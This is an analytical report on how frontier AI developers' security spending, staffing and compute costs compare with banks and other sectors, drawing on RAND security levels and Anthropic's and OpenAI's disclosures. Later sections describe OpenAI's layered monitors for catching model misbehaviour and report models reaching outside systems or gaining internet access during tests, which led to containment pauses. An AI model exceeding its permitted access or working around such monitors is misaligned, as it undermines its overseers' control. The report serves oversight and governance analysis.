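# Security Spending at Frontier AI Developers Compared with Banks, Cloud Companies, Defense Contractors and Nuclear Laboratories

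## What counts as security spending, and what AI developers have to protect

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These companies spend money on staff, software and buildings to protect files and know-how that rivals, criminals and foreign intelligence services have reason to steal. To judge whether a developer is spending enough on security, its board could compare it with banks, cloud companies, defense contractors or nuclear weapons laboratories. For the comparison to be useful, the board has to know what the developer is protecting and which costs are included in its security spending.

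### The assets

The most concentrated asset is a model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that encode what it can do. The nonprofit research organization RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, explained that a thief would want this file above others because it lets him skip the enormous computing power, the great deal of data and the many engineering improvements that training a frontier model takes. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. The thief would still need computers to run the model, at a cost that RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word), and the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, added that he can also remove the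 safety training that the developer put in before release.

Stealing model weights means copying them, so the developer still has its weights and nothing stops working. The company may therefore learn of the theft late or never, and it has no way to recall every copy. Backups, which help a company recover from ransomware, are useless here because nothing is missing. Nearly all the value of security spending on weights comes from preventing the copying or catching it while it is under way.

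The size of the file helps the defender. Frontier weights take up terabytes, and RAND counts on this to make unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent. Some arithmetic shows why. A file of two terabytes leaves the building in about four and a half hours over a line that carries one gigabit per second. If hardware holds the line to one megabit per second, the same file needs about six months. (A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download has no such file left to guard.)

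Training methods lack the bulk of model weights, and an employee could give away some of the most valuable ones in a casual conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a second RAND study, calls them algorithmic insights: the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Such improvements halved the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if he has the chips, data and engineers to use it, whereas stolen weights give him one finished model. The experts consulted for the study ranked human intelligence, which includes bribery, planting job candidates and drawing employees out in conversation, as the most serious threat to methods. Locking down a few servers does little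 against that, so much of the money has to go on people and on limiting who knows what.

Customer data is a more familiar asset than model weights. It consists of the prompts, documents and code that users send to a model, along with their account details. A thief can copy this data too, but the theft harms customers first, and the developer's position resembles that of any large online business. The distinction matters for comparisons because a developer could protect customer data well enough to satisfy every corporate client and still leave its weights vulnerable to theft by a foreign state.

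### Which costs go into the figure

In the wide sense, security spending is money spent on protecting an organization's systems, premises, staff and secrets from attackers, but published figures are often narrower. *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025), written for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, counts capital and running costs for hardware, software, personnel, contractors and outsourcing that protect information systems and digital assets. The definition does not mention guards, locks or background checks, so a company answering the survey could reasonably leave them out. According to the *NIS Investments 2025 Survey data companion document* (2025), the survey asked each organization for its "estimated" budget or spending, first for IT and then for information security, with the same five kinds of cost in both. The ratio of security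 spending to IT spending therefore compares the same kinds of cost, but it rests on estimates, and one respondent may give a planned budget where another gives actual spending.

Two other security costs are easy to miss. Engineers who rewrite a product to give intruders less to attack usually work in a product or research team, and their salaries are counted there. Cloud fees also cover some security, such as the provider's guards and locked halls, but the invoice may not list it separately. RAND observes that organizations gain a variety of protections simply by using modern platforms and cloud providers. If a company that rents servers later builds its own data center, its reported security spending rises even if its protection stays the same.

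An invented company shows how much this matters. It spends $600 million a year, half of it on computing power that it rents from a cloud provider. Its security effort looks like this:

| Yearly cost | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|
| Security team, 25 employees | $8 million | $8 million |
| Security software and outside testers | $4 million | $4 million |
| Guards, locks and staff vetting | left out | $3 million |
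| Engineers' time spent hardening products | left out | $6 million |
| Security inside the cloud fees (estimate) | left out | $3 million |
| Total | $12 million | $24 million |

Dividing the narrow count by the whole budget gives 2%. The finance department might argue that rented chips are a cost of production and exclude them, leaving a budget of $300 million and a ratio of 4%. Dividing the wide count by that smaller budget gives 8%, although the company's security is the same in each case. The 8% is slightly too high because $3 million of the wide count is part of the cloud bill excluded from the budget; removing it gives 7%. The choice of denominator matters more for a frontier developer than for most companies because computing power can be such a large part of what it buys.

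Headcounts have the same weakness. Security headcount properly means employees whose main work is security, and the invented company has 25 of them. Suppose the $6 million of engineers' time comes from 60 other people who each spend a third of their week on hardening. Adding their time gives 45 full-time equivalents, while adding all 60 as "security-adjacent" staff gives 85 people. Counts also differ in whether they include contractors. ENISA's survey asks organizations to include them, while a company that reports only its own employees leaves them out.

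Governments struggle with this too. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that most federal agencies could not accurately state the size or cost of their cyber workforce because they lacked good information on their cyber contractors and on the staff of their component bodies. *Federal cyber contracters may be earning 9x permanent salaries*, an article in The Stack, compares at least 63,934 employees at about $9.4 billion with 4,151 contractors at about $5.2 billion, or roughly $147,000 per employee and $1.26 million per contractor. The GAO called the data incomplete and unreliable. Agencies probably had better records of what they spent on contracts than of how many people worked on them, which would explain the contractor figure better than million-dollar salaries would. Any estimate of security spending per person at an AI developer could be wrong for the same reason.

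### Safety research, misuse and products for others

AI developers also spend money on safety research and misuse prevention, which sound like security but should be counted separately. Safety research aims to make models behave as their developers intend, and misuse prevention aims to stop customers from getting harmful help from a model, such as help with a weapon. Neither protects the developer's own assets from theft. RAND's study of weight theft excludes misuse through a developer's ordinary customer interface, and Anthropic's policy, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists "deployment and security measures" as separate things. If a developer reports one sum for "safety and security", that figure can't be compared directly with a bank's security budget.

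When a cloud company develops a security tool to sell, or an AI developer lets outside programmers use a model for free to find flaws in their software, the spending protects other people's systems. It counts as security spending only to the extent that the company uses the tool on its own systems.

Some costs are for both security and safety. A customer can partly copy a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, so RAND's benchmarks include limiting queries and blocking suspicious ones, though a misuse team might well run both measures. Thiergart argues that developers should also treat their own AI models as a new type of insider threat, which would make software that confines a model both a security and a safety measure. Companies should classify each measure by what it protects. If it protects both the company's assets and the public, the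 company should divide the cost between security and safety, or at least say which budget includes it.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

How much protection an asset needs depends on who is trying to take it. RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. It also defined five cumulative security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. The table lists the resources RAND assumes each class of attacker has for a single operation, and a few of the controls in each level's benchmark.

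| Attacker | People and time | Budget, up to | Typical actors | Matching level and some of its controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | SL1: multifactor authentication, access logs |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside reviews |
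| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders with fewer means but real access | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: insider-threat program, interfaces that resist copying, two independent layers of security |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
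| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5: weights on an isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The budgets cover a single operation and exclude what the attacker already has. At OC4, $10 million spread over 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which barely pays their salaries. The rest of the operation's strength comes from infrastructure and legal powers that the state built up beforehand. RAND notes that one more attack costs a state far less than developing the means to attack, and estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 operations, with budgets of up to $1 billion, are much rarer, but even that sum excludes what the state had already built up.

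RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for the lower levels. It writes that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the matching attacker, with "most" added at SL2 and SL4, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 to be "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper benchmarks are best read as a compromise between these experts, without much direct evidence from tests.

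The benchmarks list controls but not their prices, though RAND warns that cost and effort rise steeply from level to level. Much of what the upper levels require, such as more guards, vetting, specialized hardware and differently built data centers, falls outside a narrow count of cybersecurity spending. A developer moving from SL2 towards SL4 could raise its true security costs considerably while its cybersecurity budget line rose much less. In May 2025, Thiergart gave a personal estimate that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some well below that. She noted that nobody states this publicly.

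RAND has extended the scheme since 2024 without changing the original definitions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (July 2026) keep the five attacker classes and the five levels, but rename the levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights. They also add ISL1 to ISL5 for algorithmic insights, which build on the weight levels with further controls. Outside RAND, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for the top level and credits the term "SL5" to the 2024 study. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Nevo, the 2024 study's lead author, also keeps the original levels and proposes a national effort to reach the highest.

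The new labels change how to read a developer's claims. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company might reasonably protect its weights at WSL4 and its training methods at ISL2 if it believes the weights are the more likely target. Because the two levels require different spending, a developer that announces "SL4" without naming the asset hasn't given its board all the information it needs.

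## What frontier AI developers have disclosed about security staff and budgets

RAND does not put prices on its security levels, so this section looks at what developers have disclosed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a figure for its security effort at least twice, in 2024 and 2025. Both times it gave a share of its employees, which does not show how much it spent in dollars.

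Figures like these vary in reliability. Companies disclose some of them in their own documents. Others are reported by journalists or bloggers who have read a document and describe its contents. The rest are estimates, usually made by multiplying two numbers from different sources.

### Anthropic's 8% in May 2024

*Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic's blog post about its first year with a formal safety policy, is the source of the earlier figure. It reported that around 8% of the company's employees were then working on "security-adjacent areas". Anthropic said its work to defend against a wide variety of non-state attackers had taken a surge of effort. It expected the share of employees in these areas to grow as its models became more valuable to thieves.

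Anthropic doesn't define "security-adjacent" in the post. The phrase probably covers the security team along with engineers who do some security work, such as managing access to servers. The invented company with 25 security employees could count 85 people as "security-adjacent". Anthropic's wording doesn't rule out a gap of that size, so the 8% shouldn't be read as security headcount in the strict sense.

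Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which takes the number from the company's stock market filing. If Anthropic grew throughout that year, it had fewer than 940 employees in May, and 8% of them would be at most about 75 people.

The post also describes burdens that a count of security staff would miss. Anthropic considered the compromise of an insider's device its most serious risk, so it was introducing a rule that more than one person must approve sensitive actions. Employees would get access for a limited time and with as few permissions as possible. The company expected its next security standard to change every aspect of its employees' daily work. Researchers lose working time when they wait for an approval or stop to give one. If such rules take 24 minutes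 out of everyone's 40-hour week, a company of 1,000 people loses the equivalent of ten full-time employees, and the 8% would not include that lost time.

### The 5–10% range and the attackers it assumes

A year later, Anthropic gave an estimated range for the staff needed to meet a particular standard. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a public commitment to strengthen safeguards as its models become more capable. The policy sets increasingly strict AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with one standard for preventing misuse and another for preventing theft. Under version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, all of its models still had to meet only ASL-2, whose security standard aims to stop most opportunistic attackers.

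In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic expected its ASL-3 security standard to require "roughly 5-10% of employees being dedicated to security and security-adjacent work". The policy requires the standard once a model could either significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

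The standard concerns the theft of model weights, and the policy lists which thieves it has in mind:

| Type of attacker | Inside the scope of ASL-3 | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state groups | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams | About ten groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks on software flaws nobody else knows |
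| States | Programs that use broad, untargeted techniques | Programs that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new methods of attack or through an insider |
| Insiders | Employees without access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it, and insiders working for a state |

In RAND's terms the scope is close to OC3, the class of criminal groups and industrial spies, and it leaves out most of what RAND places in OC4 and OC5. The match is loose because Anthropic sorted attackers by type and method, while RAND sorted them by resources. On insiders the scope is narrower than OC3. RAND's OC3 includes disgruntled employees with real access, whereas Anthropic promised strong controls only against "basic insider risk", meaning people who can't reach the systems where the weights are. A researcher who works with the weights every day and decides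 to sell them falls outside the standard, although he needs no hacking skill at all. (The approval rules should still make his theft harder, and Anthropic said it would keep strengthening these protections.)

Anthropic leaves out the strongest attackers on the grounds that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do damage, which further tests should confirm before the company relies on ASL-3. This reasoning is sensible for weapons, since a state with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that helps beginners. It is less convincing for theft in general, because a state may want the weights to save the cost of training, study a rival's progress or supply its own industry, even if the model adds nothing to its weapons program.

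The ASL-4 security standard was meant to protect against theft by states. The policy required at least ASL-4 for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress, but Anthropic had not yet published what the standard would involve. The 5–10% staffing figure therefore applies to a program that excludes targeted state operations. A board that worries mainly about those operations has reason to treat the range as closer to a minimum, particularly since RAND expects costs to rise steeply from one security level to the next.

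Even as a guide to ASL-3, the range sets a low standard. Its lower end is below the 8% that Anthropic had reported a year earlier, so the company's share could have fallen by a third and stayed within the range. Staffing is also only one of many requirements, which include controlling who can access the weights, checking the software and hardware used to develop models, monitoring, and independent testing by well-known outside experts. A developer could have 10% of its staff in security and still fail to meet any of the others.

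Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with a new policy in 2026. The 5–10% figure is what the company expected in May 2025, and it is not evidence of a current commitment unless a later document repeats it.

### Headcount in Anthropic's stock market filing

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies submit before first selling shares to the public, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on October 26, 2026. IBTimes UK reported from the filing that Anthropic had 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, quotes the figure as "about 5,300" and cites page 228.

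With a total headcount it is tempting to apply the older percentages:

| Date | Employees | 5% | 8% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | about 940 | 47 | 75 | 94 |
| September 30, 2026 | about 5,300 | 265 | 424 | 530 |

The range of 265 to 530 people is a weak estimate. It applies an expectation from May 2025 to a workforce counted sixteen months later, after Anthropic had grown to more than five times its size at the end of 2024. To keep the share at 8%, Anthropic would have had to go from at most 75 security-adjacent people in May 2024 to 424, while other developers were competing for the same specialists. If it had hired nobody for security in that time, which is hardly plausible, the share would have dropped to about 1.4%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on its assumptions about hiring.

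The true number could also be higher. The company may have moved to stricter standards that need more people. Anthropic also plans to spend $111 billion on computing contracts with Google and $110 billion with Amazon Web Services, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted on thezvi. The guards at those companies' data centers help protect Anthropic's models but don't count as its employees.

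The cost of these employees is also hard to estimate. At $320,000 each, the figure assumed for the invented company, 265 to 530 employees would cost $85 million to $170 million a year. But Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares. According to IBTimes UK, at the end of June 2026 Anthropic had yet to record $23.7 billion in expenses for restricted stock units (shares that employees receive over time), to be recorded over an average of about 2.1 years. Spread evenly over 5,300 people, this is about $4.5 million each, or a little over $2 million a year. At that rate, the same 265 to 530 people would account for roughly $560 million to $1.1 billion a year in stock alone.

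The second calculation is surely too high for security staff if the largest grants went to executives and star researchers, and the sum is an accounting expense rather than cash. Still, the two results differ more than sixfold, and both start from the same uncertain headcount. An outsider comparing Anthropic with a bank would do better to compare the share of staff who work in security than spending. If any version of the filing reports security staff or security costs separately, that figure should replace these estimates.

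Anthropic amended the October version of its filing on November 2. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, the amendment filled in most of the missing numbers, including third-quarter results and $895.4 billion of contractual obligations. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, which uses a version with an assumed price of $74 a share, puts long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion. Most of these commitments are for computing, including any security that comes with the rented servers.

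### Threats and governance in the filing

The S-1 gives more detail about who might attack Anthropic. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warned investors in the section on cyberattacks about nation-states, state-sponsored groups and insiders with access to its systems. It also warned that people might apply for jobs under a false identity to reach proprietary information, and that outsiders might pressure employees to share it.

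The attackers described in the prospectus are largely those that ASL-3 left out in 2025. Anthropic may still be prepared for them, because lawyers write risk factors to cover whatever might go wrong, and the company may have added defenses since. But investors can't treat the 5–10% as a measure of what it takes to defend against these attackers. Recruiters and background investigators also help verify applicants' identities, and a count of security engineers would leave them out.

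Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and Mint thinks these are likely to include AI developers who train their own models on Claude's answers. On revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of the year, the estimate corresponds to roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of these customers were presumably breaking other rules, so the sum doesn't measure copying. But if Anthropic blocks the customers who are copying its models, it loses their revenue, and no security budget would include that loss. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reported that the company also delayed training a new base model by more than a month to protect its weights. A security budget would leave out the effects of that delay too.

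Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The theft of a dangerous model seems to fall within such a committee's remit. Its name doesn't show whether it approves the security budget or only hears about it, which makes a large difference to how much protection it can insist on.

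The 2025 policy was more specific about who controlled the resources. A senior Anthropic employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, was responsible for overseeing how the company carried out the policy, including whether it allocated enough resources. This officer and the chief executive had to meet the ASL-3 standard and also decided together whether the company had met it, although the policy required independent testing as part of the process. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in choosing directors.

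In 2025 Anthropic confirmed that it had built an in-house security team and an executive risk council, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, which also describes plans to sweep the company's offices for hidden surveillance devices. Anthropic had already mentioned "our security team" in May 2024, so the confirmation is little evidence that the team had grown. Later in 2025, Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) noted that the company had a new chief information security officer, Vitaly Gudanets, who came from Netflix. Hiring a senior person from a large company suggests that Anthropic takes the job seriously, but it doesn't show how many people work for him.

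### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Anthropic's percentages cannot be generalized to other developers, so each company's staffing has to be established separately. For several of them, it is hard even to decide which employees a percentage should cover.

OpenAI is the closest match to Anthropic, because AI is its whole business and nearly all of its security staff protect models, research or customers' data. Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose security engineers protect the networks and data centers that DeepMind uses. Counting only DeepMind's own employees would leave out those engineers, while counting all of Google's security staff would include people who protect email and advertising. Meta's security staff are similarly hard to count, because some of them protect its social networks.

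xAI belongs to SpaceX, which listed its shares in June 2026, as Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* mentions. SpaceX has rocket designs and satellites to protect as well as model weights, so a figure for the whole company could look generous even if the AI division had few security staff of its own. Among Chinese developers, DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so it mainly has training methods, unreleased models and customer data to guard. Alibaba develops models inside a much larger commerce and cloud group, where the counting problem is the same as at Google.

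US rules require listed companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risk and how the board oversees it, but not to disclose their security budget or how many security staff they have. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and SpaceX can therefore comply fully without disclosing either figure.

The number of pages a company devotes to risk is no substitute for figures on security staff and budgets. Hindustan Times compared an earlier draft of Anthropic's prospectus, which had about 80 pages of risk factors in a main body of 261 (31%), with SpaceX's, which had about 38 of 277 (14%). The difference could come from how dangerous each company thinks its products are or from how cautious its lawyers are, and Anthropic's risk factors range from lawsuits to human extinction.

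The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the models and the physical infrastructure behind them, and it lets the European Commission demand information to check that they do. The Commission's information requests of August 2026 could in principle reveal details of staff and controls that no company would put in a prospectus. But the Commission has to keep trade secrets confidential, so the public may never see the most useful answers. A request alone is not evidence that a company spends too little on security.

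### Estimates from job profiles and advertisements

If a company doesn't disclose how many security staff it has, an analyst can search a professional networking site for its employees and count those with "security" in their job title. This takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but it misses some security staff and wrongly counts some other employees.

Suppose an analyst finds 240 such profiles for a developer. Twenty belong to people who have left and not updated their page. Another 60 belong to people who test how well the company's models can hack, which counts as safety research under the definitions used for these comparisons. That leaves 160. Some security staff don't name their employer online, because a foreign intelligence service could use the same search to choose whom to approach. If a quarter of the team does this, the 160 visible people imply a team of about 213. The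 developer also uses 50 contractors, whose profiles name a different firm, so the total is about 263. The first count of 240 was close to that total only because the errors partly canceled out, and the analyst has no way to know that.

Although the numbers in this example are invented, the gaps are real and probably get worse towards the top of RAND's scale. A company preparing for state attackers has the most reason to tell its security staff to stay out of public view, so its visible team might shrink while its actual team grows. Counting by job title also misses engineers who design hardware limits on outgoing data, since they may well call themselves infrastructure engineers.

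Job advertisements show how many people a company says it wants, and are close to useless for estimating its current staff. One advertisement can stand for ten hires or for none, companies repeat the same position for several cities, and recruiters often fill senior posts without advertising. A sudden rise in security advertisements might mean that the team is expanding or that people are leaving it. At a company growing as fast as Anthropic, a rise may also just follow the growth of the whole workforce. Security's share of all advertisements would be a better indicator than the number of security advertisements, and it could show a change of direction some months before an official figure does.

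### Large sums that are not security budgets

OpenAI's $1 billion Daybreak commitment is far larger than the payroll estimates for Anthropic's security staff. The money is meant to help outside defenders protect their own software and networks. Society may benefit a lot, and OpenAI benefits too if the defenders fix software it uses, but helping a hospital or a software company doesn't make OpenAI's own weights harder to steal.

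Commitments of this kind also need to be adjusted before they are compared with a budget. A developer that gives outsiders free use of a model and values it at list price spends less than the stated amount. Assuming a cost of 40 cents per dollar of list price, $1 billion of free use would cost the developer $400 million. It might spread that cost over several years, whereas a security team's salaries are due every month.

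Anthropic said that safety took up about 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026, Hindustan Times reported. This figure isn't comparable with the 8% and the 5–10%, because it measures computing power rather than people. It also leaves out the computing power used to serve customers. If research took half of all the company's computing, the 6% would be 3% of the total. The week may also not be typical of the year.

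Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*. Six percent of that is about $540 million for six months, which would be a large security budget for a company of 5,300 people, but the 6% refers to safety computing, not security. The result is too high even for safety computing, because only part of the $8.95 billion was spent on research. The earlier draft of the prospectus gave no figure for safety spending, as Hindustan Times noted, and called the work "resource-intensive".

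Some safety computing may also protect the company from theft, for instance when the company uses one model to monitor others inside its network for attempts to copy files out. Readers can't tell from a single percentage how much safety computing does this.

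## Security costs paid in computing power and delayed training

Some security costs may not appear in a developer's security budget. These include the computing power used to have one model monitor another for signs of theft, training postponed until protections are ready, and research slowed because fewer people can access the models and machines. The developer has usually paid for the chips and researchers already, so its bills hardly change. It loses the other work they could have done, which economists call an opportunity cost.

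### Computing power used for monitoring

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post of August 18, 2026, OpenAI estimated its monitoring overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output. For every 100 hours of chip time that the monitored models use, the monitors need about 20 more. OpenAI added that the overhead varies a lot between workloads.

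The monitoring begins with small detectors, which inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. These examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so an alarm they can't resolve in time also delays training.

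Most of the 20% probably goes to the investigators. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of one month's research papers, explains that small detectors add almost no computation because they reuse calculations the monitored model has already made. A monitor about as capable as that model could double the computing power needed for inference. The comparison concerned filters for customer misuse, but the same reasoning should hold for monitors that look for theft. OpenAI's overhead therefore depends heavily on how often the detectors trigger the investigators.

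The 20% overhead is a share of spending on the monitored inference. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how much of its computing it monitors. If a developer spends $1 billion a month on computing and monitors $150 million worth of inference, the monitoring costs $30 million, or 3% of the $1 billion. Monitoring $400 million worth at the same 20% rate would cost $80 million, or 8%.

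OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. In August it required monitoring for training by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards, and for evaluations, if they involved tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also monitored all use of its newer model Astra with tools. By late October it was monitoring all internal traffic from its coding agent, Codex, and most workloads of models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes monitoring across most internal and external uses of its frontier models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) covers that publication but gives no newer overhead figure. The August estimate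 therefore predates much of the monitoring, which probably now uses more computing power in total unless OpenAI has made its monitors much more efficient.

### Pauses to contain models and delays to prevent theft

A developer's own security policy can stop work even when computing power is available. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards during development once a model reaches "Critical" capability, even if the company has no plans to release it. According to OpenAI's post on Astra, that level in cybersecurity includes models that can plan and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets given only a general goal. On August 7, 2026, the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal activities that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*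 (2026). Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads still had to be moved to better protected systems.

The developers stopped work in 2026 to keep their own models from reaching systems they shouldn't (containment) or to protect the models from theft.

| Developer and period | What stopped or started late | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or use tools that reach the internet | Containment, after the Hugging Face incident |
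| OpenAI, from August 7 | Astra work below the stricter security requirements | Mainly containment |
| OpenAI, two weeks in summer | RL training of the latest models intended for release | Containment |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Containment, after a model gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Some cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk RL training | Containment, after models reached outside systems during tests |
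| Anthropic, November to January | Pre-training of its next frontier model | Protection against theft, and alignment |

Containment and theft prevention overlap in practice. Disconnecting a cluster from the internet makes it harder for a model to escape and for a thief to copy files. OpenAI's monitors also look for data theft by a model, whether it acts on its own or under an outsider's control. But OpenAI gave containment as its main reason for each pause, so the pauses are not directly comparable to other companies' spending on theft prevention.

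The clearest case of a delay to prevent theft is Anthropic's. In its October filing, the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. It wanted to protect its intellectual property as well as the weights, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Developers save copies of the weights throughout pre-training, so a thief could steal one long before the model was finished, which is a good reason to have the protections ready at the start.

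On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave more detail in an essay. The company had moved the start of pre-training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. No security incident had prompted the decision. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, treats this as the delay already disclosed in the filing. That is very likely right, since Anthropic wrote in late October that it had "recently" chosen to delay. If so, adding the two periods would count the same weeks twice.

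The essay, however, makes the delay harder to classify. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei as saying that the delay was "primarily" for protecting the weights and improving the model's alignment, meaning how well its values match those of humans. He didn't say how much of the six weeks went to each. An even split would be reasonable if one team had to finish before the other could start. But if they worked at the same time and security alone needed six weeks, security accounts for the whole delay.

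Outsiders can't check the dates either. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see training begin. It accepts that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A schedule can also slip for several reasons at once. If some of the chips had arrived late, Anthropic might have lost part of the six weeks anyway, and only the rest of the delay would be due to security.

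### Research slowed by access limits

Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets, according to Mathur. OpenAI has isolated risky workloads from each other and from the internet, and has reduced permanent access rights in its research systems. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give an amount.

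Researchers lose time waiting for approvals, and dividing machines into isolated clusters wastes some computing capacity. Suppose a developer splits 2,000 chips into two isolated clusters of 1,000, and each has 200 chips free. A job that needs 400 chips can't run in either cluster, although 400 chips are idle across the two.

These losses continue as long as the limits stay in place. If the limits make the machines 5% less productive at a developer that spends $1 billion a month on computing, the loss is $600 million a year. A developer that built its systems around isolation from the start would probably lose less than one that has to convert existing systems in a hurry. Neither is likely to record the loss, because the chips cost the same whether they are in use or idle.

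### What a month's delay could cost

Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $1.5 billion a month. If every machine had stood idle for six weeks, Anthropic would have wasted about $2.1 billion, at least twelve times the $85 million to $170 million that its security staff might cost in a year at ordinary salaries.

The $1.5 billion is an upper bound, and the real loss is almost certainly far below it. Customers went on using Claude, and smaller research projects continued, as IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reported. The machines set aside for the new model could also do other work. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* observed that a shortage of computing power can limit Anthropic's sales, so the company may well have had paying uses for them. The cost of the delay in wasted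 computing is:

monthly computing spending × months of delay × share reserved for the training run × share of the planned value lost

The last share depends on the replacement work. If the machines do something half as valuable as the planned training, half the value is lost. Anthropic hasn't disclosed either share, so the table uses invented ones for a delay of one month:

| Share of computing reserved for the run | Machines stand idle | Other work is worth half as much | Other work is worth 90% as much |
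|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.5 billion | $750 million | $150 million |
| 40% | $600 million | $300 million | $60 million |
| 20% | $300 million | $150 million | $30 million |

The amounts in the table range from $30 million to $1.5 billion, and the lower ones seem more realistic for a company short of computing power. Anthropic was growing quickly, so a month in late 2026 probably cost more than the average month in the first half. If its spending had doubled by then, all the amounts would double.

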